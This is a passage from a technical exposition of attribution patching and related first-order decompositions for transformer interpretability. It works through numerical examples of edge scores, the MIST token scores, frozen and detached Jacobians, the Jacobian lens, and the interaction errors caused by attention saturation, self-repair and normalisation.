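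A single split can still compare heads from different layers. The residual stream at a given layer is the sum of the starting embedding and the outputs of all earlier components, so its displacement is the sum of their displacements. Multiplying each displacement by the gradient with respect to the residual stream at that layer, instead of the gradient at the component's own output, counts every contribution once. As in the exact logit split, though, the effect an early head has through a later head is attributed to the later head.

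### Computing the scores

Attribution patching computes a score for every internal value from the same few runs:

1. Run the model on the comparison input and store its activations and the output F(e).
2. Run it on the expansion input and store the same things, with output F(s).
3. Run one backward pass from F(s). This gives the gradient with respect to every stored activation. (Training uses a similar pass to get gradients for the model's weights, which aren't needed here.)
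4. For each part, multiply the gradient by the displacement to get the first-order score.
5. Add the scores over a complete cut and subtract the sum from F(e) − F(s) to get the residual.

The fifth step takes no extra compute, but it is needed only for a split. A researcher who just wants candidates for activation patching can sort the scores and stop after the fourth step.

The following case uses invented numbers. A prompt has three positions, and the state at each position has two coordinates.

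| Position | Gradient | Displacement | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.4, −0.2) | (1, 0.5) | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.3) | (2, 1) | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.1) | (0.5, 0) | −0.1 + 0 = −0.1 |

The scores sum to 0.7. If the log-probability rises by 1.1, the residual is 0.4, more than a third of the change. The calculation doesn't show which positions the residual belongs to, or whether it comes from each position's own curvature or from interactions. Multiplying every score by 1.1/0.7 to make them sum to 1.1 isn't justified, because it assumes that the error is proportional to the scores.

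The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of how many parts there are. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda puts the speedup at roughly 30,000 times. For single neurons, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B.

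### Dividing one state into directions

We can also divide a single state into parts in many ways. For example, position 1 in the table has a score of 0.3, which is the sum of 0.4 from its first coordinate and −0.1 from its second. The first coordinate has a larger effect than the whole state because the second has a negative effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this is the only way in which it can happen, to first order. Let w be the gradient and d the displacement of the state, and let u be a direction of length 1. Copying only the part of the displacement that lies along u moves the state by (u · d)u, so its first-order effect is

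(w · u)(u · d).

These effects, summed over a full set of perpendicular directions, equal w · d, the first-order effect of the whole state. If one of them is larger than the total, the others must sum to a negative number.

The negative part need not be a separate mechanism in the model. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example, the gradient is (1, 1) and the displacement is (1, 0), so copying the whole state has an effect of 1. Copying along the direction halfway between these two vectors has an effect of 1.207, and copying along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The second prompt doesn't change the second coordinate, but copying along the halfway direction moves that coordinate by 0.354 because the direction isn't aligned with the displacement. Copying along the perpendicular direction moves it back by the same amount. The extra effect of 0.207 comes from the way we divided the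 state.

This matters for methods that search for a direction with a large effect. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that copying along it makes the model give the second prompt's answer. With the usual training loss, which rewards a higher probability for that answer, the learned direction's median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole final state, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the whole state's effect, its effect typically differed by 3.0%. Changing the objective removed most of the excess without changing the network, so a larger effect is weak evidence that a direction isolates a concept better.

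In a first-order split, any set of perpendicular directions gives scores with the same sum, however meaningless the directions are, so a correct total doesn't validate the parts. Attribution patching avoids the search for directions by estimating the effect of the whole state, but it doesn't show which directions to use if we want to split that effect into parts. Features from learned dictionaries usually aren't perpendicular, so the effects of patching them separately need not add up to the effect of patching the whole state, even to first order.

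### Scoring connections between components

An attention head's score combines its effects through every later component. Edge attribution patching separates these effects by scoring the connections between components, called edges. If an early head adds a vector to the residual stream and a later head reads the stream, the edge between them is the early head's contribution to the later head's input. The edge's score is the displacement of the early head's output multiplied by the gradient with respect to the later head's input, again summed over coordinates. The same backward pass gives the gradients for all the later components, so scoring every edge still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

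Syed and colleagues used this method to look for circuits, small subnetworks that account for a model's performance on a task. They took the absolute value of each edge's score, averaged over pairs of prompts, and kept the highest-scoring edges. They compared the method with ACDC, an automated search based on activation patching, on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out. The edge scores recovered the known circuit better on two tasks, and ACDC did better on the third when it used the KL divergence as its output. Syed and colleagues point out that the known circuits are imperfect, so the comparison measures agreement with earlier human work.

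Some sets of edges form a split. The scores of the edges into a single receiver add up to the score of its whole input, and the edges into the final logits form a complete cut. Adding the scores of all the edges in the model would count the same influence many times, as adding scores across layers does.

Absolute values also can't be used to divide up a change, because they discard the signs of the scores. Two edges with scores of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel in the output, but their absolute values sum to 1. Kramár and colleagues likewise take absolute values before averaging over prompts. This is sensible when searching for components, because a component with opposite effects on different prompts could otherwise seem unimportant.

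### Prompts of different lengths

The displacement of a position is well defined only if that position has a counterpart in the other prompt, so researchers usually construct prompts that match token for token. Kramár and colleagues paired "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" with "City: Beijing, Country: China" after checking that each name was a single token. If "Beijing" were two tokens, every later position would be compared with the wrong one.

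When two sentences don't match, Tanyel and Ayvaz divide both into regions, such as subject and verb, and pair the last tokens of corresponding regions. The paired tokens can still be at different positions in their sentences, as they were in their data for 4% to 28% of the pairs that tested number agreement and 62% to 66% of those that tested gender agreement. The displacement then includes the effect of position as well as the change in wording. Pairing only the last tokens also leaves out the rest of each region, so the scores may not account for the whole change.

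The final position's state after the last block is a complete cut even when the prompts have different lengths. One can therefore always split the change there by the components that wrote to it, but this split doesn't show which words mattered.

### Ranking the tokens of a chain of reasoning

*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these comparison points to shorten the chains of reasoning that language models often write before they answer. These chains improve accuracy but take time to write. The paper's method, MIST, scores the tokens in each chain, deletes the low-scoring ones, and trains the model on the shortened chains so that it learns to write less.

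Each token gets two scores, both based on the log-probability of the correct answer. The removal score (they call it necessity) is the drop in this log-probability from setting the token's state to zero in the full chain. The insertion score (sufficiency) is the gain from replacing the state at the prompt's final position with the token's state, in a run without any chain. Insertion thus compares states from different positions in different runs, which avoids the need for a matching position but gives the later layers a very artificial input.

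Doing this for every token would require a separate run each time, so MIST linearises both interventions at each layer. Write h for the token's state in the full chain, k for the state at the final position of the prompt without a chain, and g and g′ for the gradients at these two states. Then

removal ≈ g · h, and insertion ≈ g′ · (h − k).

One backward pass on the full chain gives all the removal scores, and one on the short prompt gives all the insertion scores.

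The two scores pick out different tokens. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to score 100 reference solutions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and found an average rank correlation of −0.07 between the two scores. The top 30% of tokens by each score had an overlap of 0.28, about the level expected by chance. In an example about money, removal gave higher scores to the numbers that later steps used and to the final result, while insertion gave higher scores to words about buying and spending. A token can be necessary in a complete chain but reveal little about the answer on its own, like one input of an AND function.

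Zhao and colleagues tested the approximation on eight chains by shrinking one token's state at one layer by increasing amounts and comparing the measured drop with the linear prediction. Among the quarter of cases with the largest effects, the median drop stayed within about 10% of the prediction. But a median can hide large errors in both directions, and this selection leaves out cases where the true effect is small but the predicted one is large. They also compared the top 30% of tokens selected by the estimates with those selected by the exact interventions, and found 72% agreement for removal and 68% for insertion.

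MIST shortened chains better than the alternatives Zhao and colleagues tested. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced 21.3% fewer tokens after training with MIST, and its accuracy fell by 2.4%. With TokenSkip, which uses a separate model to score the tokens, it produced 20.0% fewer and its accuracy fell by 4.3%. On harder problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose by 5.3% with MIST and fell by 4.1% with TokenSkip. Zhao and colleagues describe these accuracy figures as relative changes in one place and as percentage points in another. Using only one of the two scores or only one layer gave worse results.

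MIST's scores can't add up to a change in log-probability, and the method doesn't require them to. MIST adds the scores from all layers, so it counts the same influence repeatedly. It also weights each layer by how strongly that layer's output points towards the answer token, and gives zero weight to layers that point away from it. Before combining the removal and insertion scores, it then shifts each set to average zero over the chain and rescales it. The final scores therefore sum to zero for every chain, however much the reasoning raised the answer's log-probability.

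Another problem with the insertion scores is that every token is inserted at the same final position, so no run could contain all the insertions together. Zhao and colleagues describe MIST as an estimator of importance, not an exact causal decomposition. To split the chain's contribution, one would have to pick a single layer, include the prompt's positions as well as the chain's, and choose a comparison point for them all. The prompt without the chain can't directly supply one, because it has no states at the chain's positions.

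## When the first-order scores add up

Even when the parts form a complete cut, their first-order scores can sum to more or less than the actual change in the output. The size of this residual depends on how the output behaves between the expansion point and the comparison point, and for some functions it is always zero.

### Straight lines and straight pieces

An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Its slopes are the same everywhere, and the constant cancels when we subtract two outputs, so the first-order scores add up exactly to the change in output between any two points. A logit difference is affine in the components' direct contributions if we fix the scale of the final normalisation, which is why the earlier two-token example split into exactly 2 + 2.

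A network of matrix multiplications, added constants (biases) and ReLUs is piecewise affine. Each neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0, and as long as no neuron switches, the network is one affine function. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a linear region, and the residual is zero if the expansion point and the comparison point lie in the same region. Each region is convex, so it also contains the line between them.

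If a neuron turns on or off between the start and end points, the slope at the start doesn't describe the whole path. For example, ReLU(x − 1) rises by 2 when x goes from 0 to 3, but its first-order score is 0 because the neuron is off at x = 0. Expanding at x = 3 and moving back to 0 gives a score of −3, while the true change is −2.

Biases matter when the comparison point is zero. Within one region the output is g · x + c, where g is the gradient and c is a constant that depends on the biases and on which neurons are on. Gradient times input therefore returns the output minus c, and it can go wrong in two ways:

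- ReLU(2x + 1) is 7 at x = 3, and gradient times input is 6. This is the true change, because the output at zero is 1. But the score doesn't account for the whole output, since the bias supplies the remaining 1.
- ReLU(2x − 1) is 5 at x = 3, and gradient times input is again 6. The output at zero is 0, so the true change is only 5. The neuron switches off at x = 0.5, and the score is too large by 1.

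Without biases, neither problem arises. Shrinking the network's input towards zero then shrinks every neuron's input by the same factor, so no neuron switches before the network's input reaches zero, and gradient times input equals the entire output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, traces this observation to 2019 work by Mohan and colleagues on networks that remove noise from images. The result doesn't carry over directly to transformers, which also contain normalisation and attention.

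### A bound for smooth functions

For smooth functions, the residual has an upper limit that depends on the curvature. Let M be the largest norm of the Hessian at any point on the line from s to e, where the norm of a matrix is the most that it can stretch a vector of length 1. Let d be the displacement of all the parts together. Then

|residual| ≤ ½ M‖d‖².

We can see why by moving from s to e at a constant speed over one unit of time. At the start, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of the scores. The bound on the Hessian means this rate can change by at most M‖d‖² per unit of time, so after a time t it differs from its starting value by at most M‖d‖²t. The factor of one half is the average of t from 0 to 1.

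Halving the displacement cuts the bound to a quarter or less, because the shorter line is part of the longer one and M can't be larger on it.

The function xy shows when the bound is tight. Its Hessian has norm 1 everywhere. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives ‖d‖² = 2 and a bound of 1, which equals the residual. Stopping at (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.25 for both. But moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) gives a bound of 0.5 although the residual is 0, because the bound assumes that the displacement points in the direction of greatest curvature. (The bound for log-probabilities in terms of the range of logit changes is tighter because it uses the particular form of the softmax.)

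M is hard to find for a whole language model because it requires the Hessian at every point along the line. Measuring the residual takes no extra runs, so the bound is more useful for predicting how the error changes with the size of the displacement.

### Euler's theorem and gradient times input

Gradient times input follows a simple rule for homogeneous functions. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number c multiplies its output by cᵏ:

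F(cx) = cᵏF(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to c and then setting c to 1 gives Euler's theorem,

x · ∇F(x) = kF(x),

where ∇F(x) is the gradient at x. The left side is gradient times input, summed over all the inputs. When k is positive, the output at zero is zero, so the true effect of removing the whole input has size F(x), and the scores estimate k times that amount.

A ReLU network without biases has degree 1, so its scores sum to exactly its output. A product of two linear functions has degree 2, so its scores sum to twice its output. Dividing a vector by its standard deviation has degree 0, because rescaling the vector doesn't change the result. Its scores therefore sum to zero, which is the failure described earlier for deleting a state just before normalisation.

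Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, work through a case of degree 2 that is modelled on attention. A query Q and a key K both come from the same input X, and their product A = QK determines how much attention one position pays to another. With X = 3 and weights of 4 and 5, Q is 12, K is 15 and A is 180. Setting X to zero sets A to zero, so the true change has size 180. The gradient has one term for the path through Q and another for the path through K:

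4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120.

Multiplying it by X gives a score of 360, twice the true change. Each term holds the other factor fixed, although both fall to zero together.

In this calculation X is the only part, so the error comes entirely from its own curvature. If we treat Q and K as two parts instead, each has a score of 180, which is correct for each alone because removing either one removes the whole product. The error then comes entirely from their interaction, as for the AND function expanded at (1, 1). Expanding A at X = 0 would give a score of 0, because A = 20X² is flat there.

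The factor of exactly 2 also depends on using zero as the comparison point. If X instead falls from 3 to 2, A falls from 180 to 80. The score is 120 and the true change is 100, so the score is only 20% too large. Edin and colleagues correct the overcount by dividing the gradient by two at each such product.

Transformers combine homogeneous operations of different degrees with operations that aren't homogeneous, such as the softmax. Gradient-times-input scores therefore don't sum to a fixed multiple of a transformer's output.

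### Exactness by freezing

Many nonlinear steps in a transformer multiply a vector by something that also depends on the input, such as an attention weight or a normalisation factor. Many newer feed-forward blocks also multiply each entry of a vector by its own number, called a gate. If we hold these multipliers at the values they had in one run, only additions and matrix multiplications remain. The logits are then an affine function of the token embeddings, so they split exactly into one term for each token plus a term for the biases.

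#### One vector for each source token

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, compute this split during an ordinary run. They write the state at each position as a sum of pieces, one for each token up to that position and one for the biases. At the start, the only nonzero piece at a position is its own embedding. Each layer then updates the pieces separately:

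1. Normalisation subtracts each piece's own mean and divides every piece by the standard deviation of the whole state.
2. Attention combines the pieces that belong to the same source token, using the observed attention weights.
3. The feed-forward block replaces each neuron's activation function by its tangent line at the observed input. It multiplies every piece by the slope and adds the intercept to the bias piece.

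After the last layer, the pieces give each token's contribution to every logit. To measure a token's importance, Oh and Schuler subtract its contribution from the logits, apply the softmax again and record the drop in the next token's log-probability. This takes only one run of the model for all the tokens. Because they recompute the softmax instead of using its slope, the drop can be large even when the gradient has saturated. The drops for different tokens needn't add up, although the contributions to the logits do.

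In an OPT language model with about 125 million parameters, this measure correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient sizes. Oh and Schuler's regressions suggest that the models relied mainly on words that tend to occur together, and less on grammatical relations.

#### The detached Jacobian

Golden, whose paper was later retitled *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, gets a similar split using the software that computes gradients. The software lets a user "detach" a value, so that the gradient calculation treats it as a constant but the model's output doesn't change. Golden detaches the normalisation factors, the attention weights and the gates, then computes the Jacobian, which is a table of a function's slopes with one row for each output. The result is called the detached Jacobian and has one matrix for each input token.

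Many open-weight models have no biases in their linear layers. For these models, multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the final vector that the model computes its logits from. The ordinary Jacobian didn't reproduce this vector. Golden tested models from several families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and found a relative error of around 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ with 16-bit, so the error comes from rounding.

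The activation function Swish, which is x times the sigmoid of x, is not homogeneous of degree 1, although Golden describes it that way. The description would be true only if the sigmoid were constant. When x doubles from 1 to 2, Swish more than doubles, from 0.731 to 1.762.

Two exact splits of Swish can also give x different scores. At x = 1, freezing the sigmoid gives x a score of 0.731 and leaves no remainder. Using the tangent line, as Oh and Schuler do, gives x a score of 0.928 (the slope times x) and adds −0.197 to the bias term. Both splits add up to 0.731, so exactness alone is no reason to prefer either score.

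#### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic use freezing in attribution graphs, which show how a model reaches a prediction through a network of features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks from such features. This replacement is inexact. For an 18-layer model, the largest version gave the same most likely token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (They chose prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.)

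For a particular prompt, adding each block's reconstruction error back as a constant removes the mismatch. If the attention weights and normalisation factors are also frozen, all the activations and logits match the original exactly, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that a feature's input must pass before the feature turns on.

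Much of this exactness comes from the error terms. They have no inputs in the graph, so the graph doesn't explain anything that reaches the answer through them.

### Why an exact reconstruction can mispredict a change

A frozen map gives the right output at the input where we froze it, but usually the wrong gradient. The gradient of a product has a term for each factor, and freezing one factor removes the term that contains its derivative.

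If we freeze Q at 12 in the example from Edin and colleagues, A becomes 12 × 5X = 60X, which gives the correct value of 180 at X = 3. The table compares this frozen version with the ordinary gradient as X changes.

| Change in X | True change in A | Ordinary gradient | Q frozen at 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 2.9 | −11.8 | −12 | −6 |
| 3 to 2 | −100 | −120 | −60 |
| 3 to 0 | −180 | −360 | −180 |

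When we remove the whole input, the frozen version gives the exact change, while the gradient predicts twice the true change. For the smallest step, the gradient is almost right, but the frozen version predicts only about half of the true change. An even smaller step wouldn't make the frozen version more accurate, because its slope is 60 and the true slope is 120.

Golden therefore says that the near-exact reconstruction holds only at the original input, not at nearby ones, and computes new matrices for each sequence. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that matching outputs don't guarantee that the frozen model uses the same mechanisms as the original. They compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. But a first-order Taylor approximation also has the right slopes at that point, which a frozen model need not have.

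Changing a token usually changes the multipliers as well as the vectors they multiply. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token that supplies 2 and a weight of 0.1 to a token that supplies 1, so its output is 1.9. If we replace the first token with one that supplies 0 and keep the weights frozen, the predicted output is 0.1. But if the new token gets a weight of only 0.2, the second token's weight rises to 0.8, and the actual output is 0.8.

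A token that mainly influences where the model attends can therefore look unimportant in a frozen split. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completed with "DAG", the word "National" had very little influence. They suspect that it mainly contributed to the attention patterns, which the graph treats as given. When they perturbed features in the original model, the results generally agreed qualitatively with their graphs, with some deviations.

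*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs. Edin and colleagues freeze the normalisation factors but not the attention weights, because they think the attention weights may contain crucial information. A fully frozen split is best suited to the narrower task of finding what each token supplied, given where the model attended.

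### Averaging the slopes: the Jacobian lens

A detached Jacobian describes a single input, while the Jacobian lens uses the same linear map for every input. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the lens in July 2026 to translate a model's intermediate states into words the model is disposed to output.

To build the map for one layer, we run the model on many prompts and compute the Jacobian of the final residual-stream state at each position with respect to the chosen layer's state at the same or an earlier position. The map J is the average of these matrices over prompts and pairs of positions. For a state h from that layer, the lens gives a list of token probabilities,

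softmax(W norm(Jh)),

where norm is the model's final normalisation and W is the matrix that turns the final state into logits. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies the last two steps directly to h. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) also contrasts the Jacobian lens with the tuned lens, which learns its map from examples instead of deriving it from slopes.

If we ignore the normalisation, a token's lens score is gradient times input, with an average gradient in place of the gradient for the current prompt. Since J is fixed, this score splits exactly among the components whose outputs make up h. However, their contributions add up to the lens score, which can differ from the model's logit for that token on that prompt.

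#### What survives the average

Averaging gives a map that we can compute once for a model and use on any text. It also changes what the scores mean. As *U-Space* (2026) explains, the direction for a token reflects the model's general disposition to express that token, not the token's role in a particular prompt.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions in a state have a strong effect on the readout. For a direction v of length 1,

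‖Jv‖ = a × r × q.

Here a is the average size of the response to a small push along v, r is the fraction of it that remains after averaging over later positions, and q is the fraction that remains after averaging over contexts. Ostrow and colleagues write r and q as two "coherence" parameters. If the response is (3, 0) in one context and (0, 4) in another, the average size is 3.5, but the average response is (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5, so q is about 0.71. If the two responses are equal and opposite, q is 0, and the direction disappears from the lens even though it matters in both contexts. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", which forces the model to process familiar features differently.

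Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained to track several hidden quantities. When the quantities differed in how long they stayed relevant, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every training run. When they differed in how quickly they changed across positions, the lens ranked them as predicted in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy models with an easy task.

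An average Jacobian also needn't resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-14B, and plotted how strongly each one stretches different directions. The average Jacobian's pattern was distinct from those of the individual Jacobians, so the average would be a poor substitute for the current prompt's own gradient in a first-order decomposition.

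#### The best straight line through many states

There is one sense in which the average slope is the best available. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the rest of the model as a function f from a state h to the average of the current and later final states. If the states follow a normal distribution, a theorem by Stein says that the average Jacobian of f equals

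Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹,

which is the slope of the least-squares linear fit to f. In that case, no other linear map combined with a suitable constant predicts f(h) with a smaller average squared error.

Even the best linear fit can be poor. If f(x) = x² and x follows a standard normal distribution, the slope 2x averages to 0 and the best straight line is the constant 1, which captures none of the variation in f. The lens formula has no constant term, so the corresponding readout would be 0 for every x.

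Ostrow and colleagues object that the states in transformers are far from normally distributed, because a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues do derive an exact expression for the resulting gap between the average Jacobian and the least-squares slope, so the objection mainly concerns how large the gap is. In Qwen3-8B, they found that this gap and the error from curvature both shrink as the chosen layer gets closer to the output. They use this to explain why the lens works badly in early layers. (They also add the squares of the two errors to get an overall error, but one is an error in a prediction and the other a difference between matrices, so the sum is hard to interpret.)

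The average also hides which positions influence each other. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the total squared slope. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or a close neighbour, and others involved a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. They also measured how often the lens shows the expected intermediate concepts. Averaged over six tasks, this score rose from 18.7 to 22.1 when they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs. With only the strongest 1%, it fell to 16.5, so many of the weaker pairs also carry useful information.

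## How attention and later layers produce interactions

Every transformer layer applies attention, normalisation and the activation functions in the feed-forward block. Each of these operations is nonlinear and causes a different kind of error in first-order scores. Activation patching reveals some of these errors when it changes one part at a time, but others appear only when several parts change together.

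### Weights multiplied by values

An attention head uses a softmax to compute a weight for each position, then multiplies that weight by the position's value vector. When the prompt changes, the weight and the value often change together.

Suppose the attention weight for one position rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and the value's effect on the output at full weight rises from 0 to 5. The output rises from 0.1 × 0 = 0 to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A first-order expansion at the starting point gives the weight a score of 0.8 × 0 = 0, because the value has no effect yet, and gives the value a score of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The scores sum to 0.5, and the missing 4.0 is the product of the two changes, 0.8 × 5. The output is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, so neither factor contributes curvature on its own, and the whole residual is interaction.

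Expanding at the endpoint instead overestimates the change. Moving back to the starting point gives scores of −4.0 for the weight and −4.5 for the value, which sum to −8.5, but the output falls by only 4.5.

In a real model, a source position's key and value both come from its own state, while the query comes from the current position's state. If each position's state is treated as one part, changes in the attention weight due to the key add to the source position's own curvature, while changes due to the query create an interaction between the two positions.

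The query and key also multiply each other, so an effect can depend on all three vectors. Most papers call the product of a query and a key an attention score, but this section calls it a match to avoid confusion with first-order scores. Suppose the query and key each have one coordinate, q and k, that moves from 0 to 1, and the match exceeds that of the only competing position by 8qk − 4. The weight is then 0.018 unless both q and k change, which raises it to 0.982. If the value's effect also moves from 0 to 5, the output rises by 4.91, but changing only one or two of the three raises it by at most 0.09. The first-order scores sum to 0.09 and every second-order term is zero, so the missing effect doesn't appear in the Hessian either.

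### Saturated attention

With two positions, the first position's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is its match minus the other position's match. Kramár and colleagues note that the same S-shaped curve applies with more positions if only one key changes, since the other positions' matches then stay fixed. The curve's slope at weight w is w(1 − w), so it is steepest at w = 0.5 and nearly flat when w is close to 0 or 1.

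| Change in the gap | True change in the weight | Prediction from the starting slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 to −8 | −0.999 | −0.005 |
| 8 to 0 | −0.500 | −0.003 |
| 1 to 0 | −0.231 | −0.197 |
| 0 to −8 | −0.500 | −2.000 |

In the first row, the head moves almost all of its attention from one position to the other, but the gradient predicts almost no change. If the model uses the position's value, the query or key that caused the move gets a score near zero despite its large effect. In the last row, the gradient predicts a weight of −1.5, although attention weights can't be negative. Expanding the first row at its midpoint, where the gap is 0 and the slope is 0.25, gives a predicted change of −16 × 0.25 = −4, which is four times too large.

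When a single key or query causes the change, this error is own curvature, and patching that one vector measures its true effect. But several parts may contribute to the same match. If two parts each lower a score gap of 8 by 4, either one alone lowers the attention weight by 0.018, while both together lower it by 0.500, so most of their joint effect is an interaction.

Kramár and colleagues looked for this failure in Pythia-12B, using the prompt pair about Barcelona and Beijing. They ranked attention components by measured effect and by first-order score. Many components that ranked high by measured effect ranked much lower by first-order score, and queries and keys were especially common among them. For many of these missed queries and keys, patching substantially changed some attention weight, as we would expect from saturation. Recomputing the softmax instead of using its slope removed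 much of the error. These two results make saturation a likely explanation for many of the misses, but a large change in attention alone doesn't prove it, because the weight could also have started on the steep part of the curve.

### Redundant positions

A head can also attend to several positions that supply the same information. In an example from Edin and colleagues, three positions have attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If we lower the first position's attention score until it gets no weight, the softmax gives all the weight to the second position, whose value is also 1, so the output doesn't change. Lowering only the second position's score doesn't change the output either. If we lower both, the third position gets all the weight and the output falls to 0.

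Both single-part effects are therefore 0 and the joint effect is −1, as for the OR function when we start with both inputs present. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They compare it to Judea Pearl's firing squad example, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have killed him. Stopping one soldier wouldn't have saved him, so testing the soldiers one at a time suggests that neither caused his death.

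#### Why the gradient vanishes

Write aⱼ for the match at position j, wⱼ for its weight, and gⱼ for the slope of the output F with respect to that weight. Raising aⱼ raises wⱼ at a rate of wⱼ(1 − wⱼ) and lowers every other weight wₖ at a rate of wⱼwₖ. The chain rule gives

∂F/∂aⱼ = gⱼwⱼ(1 − wⱼ) − (sum over k ≠ j of gₖwⱼwₖ).

The weights sum to 1, so 1 − wⱼ is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this into the first term gives

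∂F/∂aⱼ = wⱼ × (sum over k ≠ j of wₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)).

The bracket is gⱼ minus the attention-weighted average of all the slopes. A small change in a match therefore affects the output only to the extent that the slope at its position differs from that average. In the example, the average is 1 and the first two positions each have a slope of 1, so both gradients are 0.

Real values are rarely identical, and softmax weights are never exactly zero. Edin and colleagues therefore choose a small threshold ε and call positions with larger weights significant. If gⱼ is the same at all significant positions, their terms in the sum cancel, and only positions with weights of at most ε remain. For any significant position j, this gives

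|∂F/∂aⱼ| ≤ ε wⱼ × (sum over the other, insignificant positions k of |gⱼ − gₖ|).

The bound goes to zero as ε does. It is less informative for long prompts, because thousands of tiny attention weights can add up to much of the total attention.

For example, matches of 5, 5 and 0 give weights of 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003. Lowering either of the first two matches by 10 reduces the output by 0.003, but lowering both reduces it by 0.983. The first-order score for each of these two changes is −0.017.

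The first-order scores in this example nearly equal the effect of changing each match alone, so activation patching of single matches wouldn't reveal the problem. An earlier component could lower both matches at once, for instance by changing their shared query. Its first-order score would be about −0.033, although changing it alone has an effect of −0.983. Patching that component would reveal the full effect, but the part that the first-order score misses would now count as curvature in that component instead of an interaction between the matches.

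Edin and colleagues accept that the joint effect isn't always the right quantity to estimate. If an intervention changes only one match, the right quantity is that match's individual effect. For a component in an early layer, it is hard to tell which matches in later layers will change together, because the number of paths from the component to those matches grows exponentially with depth.

#### How often it happens

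To count cases of self-repair in real models, Edin and colleagues set ε to 0.01 and looked at the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by gⱼwⱼ. They kept the lists of weights with at least two significant positions and counted a list as self-repair if the standard deviation of gⱼ across those positions was less than a tenth of the mean.

Every input contained cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The thresholds were only meant to produce a countable set of cases, so these numbers don't measure how much of a model's attention is redundant. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes 102,400 lists of attention weights for a 100-token prompt, so even 1,200 cases could be a small share.

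Edin and colleagues removed the two largest matches separately and together in the cases they found. In Llama-3.2-1B, on a fact-checking dataset, removing both consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. Because they had selected cases where the theory predicts this, the result shows that the mechanism operates in a trained model, but not how much it contributes to the residual of a typical split.

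### Normalisation, gates and backup components

#### Normalisation

Normalisation divides the whole residual stream by one scale, so a component that makes the vector longer shrinks every other component's contribution.

Suppose two heads each add 3 in the direction that a logit depends on, and the rest of the residual stream adds 8 in a perpendicular direction. The vector's length is √(6² + 8²) = 10. Normalisation divides by the standard deviation, which is proportional to the length once the mean is zero, so we divide by the length for simplicity. The logit is then 6/10 = 0.6, and each head contributes 0.3 if we hold the scale fixed.

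Removing one head shortens the vector to 8.54, which raises the other head's contribution from 0.3 to 0.351, so the logit falls by only 0.249. Removing both heads lowers it by 0.6, more than the sum of their separate effects. The gradient underestimates even the separate effects, predicting a fall of 0.192 for each head. The two scores therefore account for 0.384 of the total fall of 0.6. Roughly half of the residual comes from the curvature of each head's separate effect, and the other half comes from the interaction between the heads.

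Edin and colleagues credit Rushing and Nanda with identifying this rescaling as a form of self-repair. The amount of rescaling depends on the comparison point. Deleting a component usually changes the scale, but replacing its output with one of similar size and direction may hardly change it.

#### Gated feed-forward blocks

In GPT-2 and Pythia, a neuron applies the curved function GeLU to a single number. In Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, a neuron instead computes two numbers from the same residual stream, applies a curved function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. This gives the neuron the same two problems as attention, a flat region and a product.

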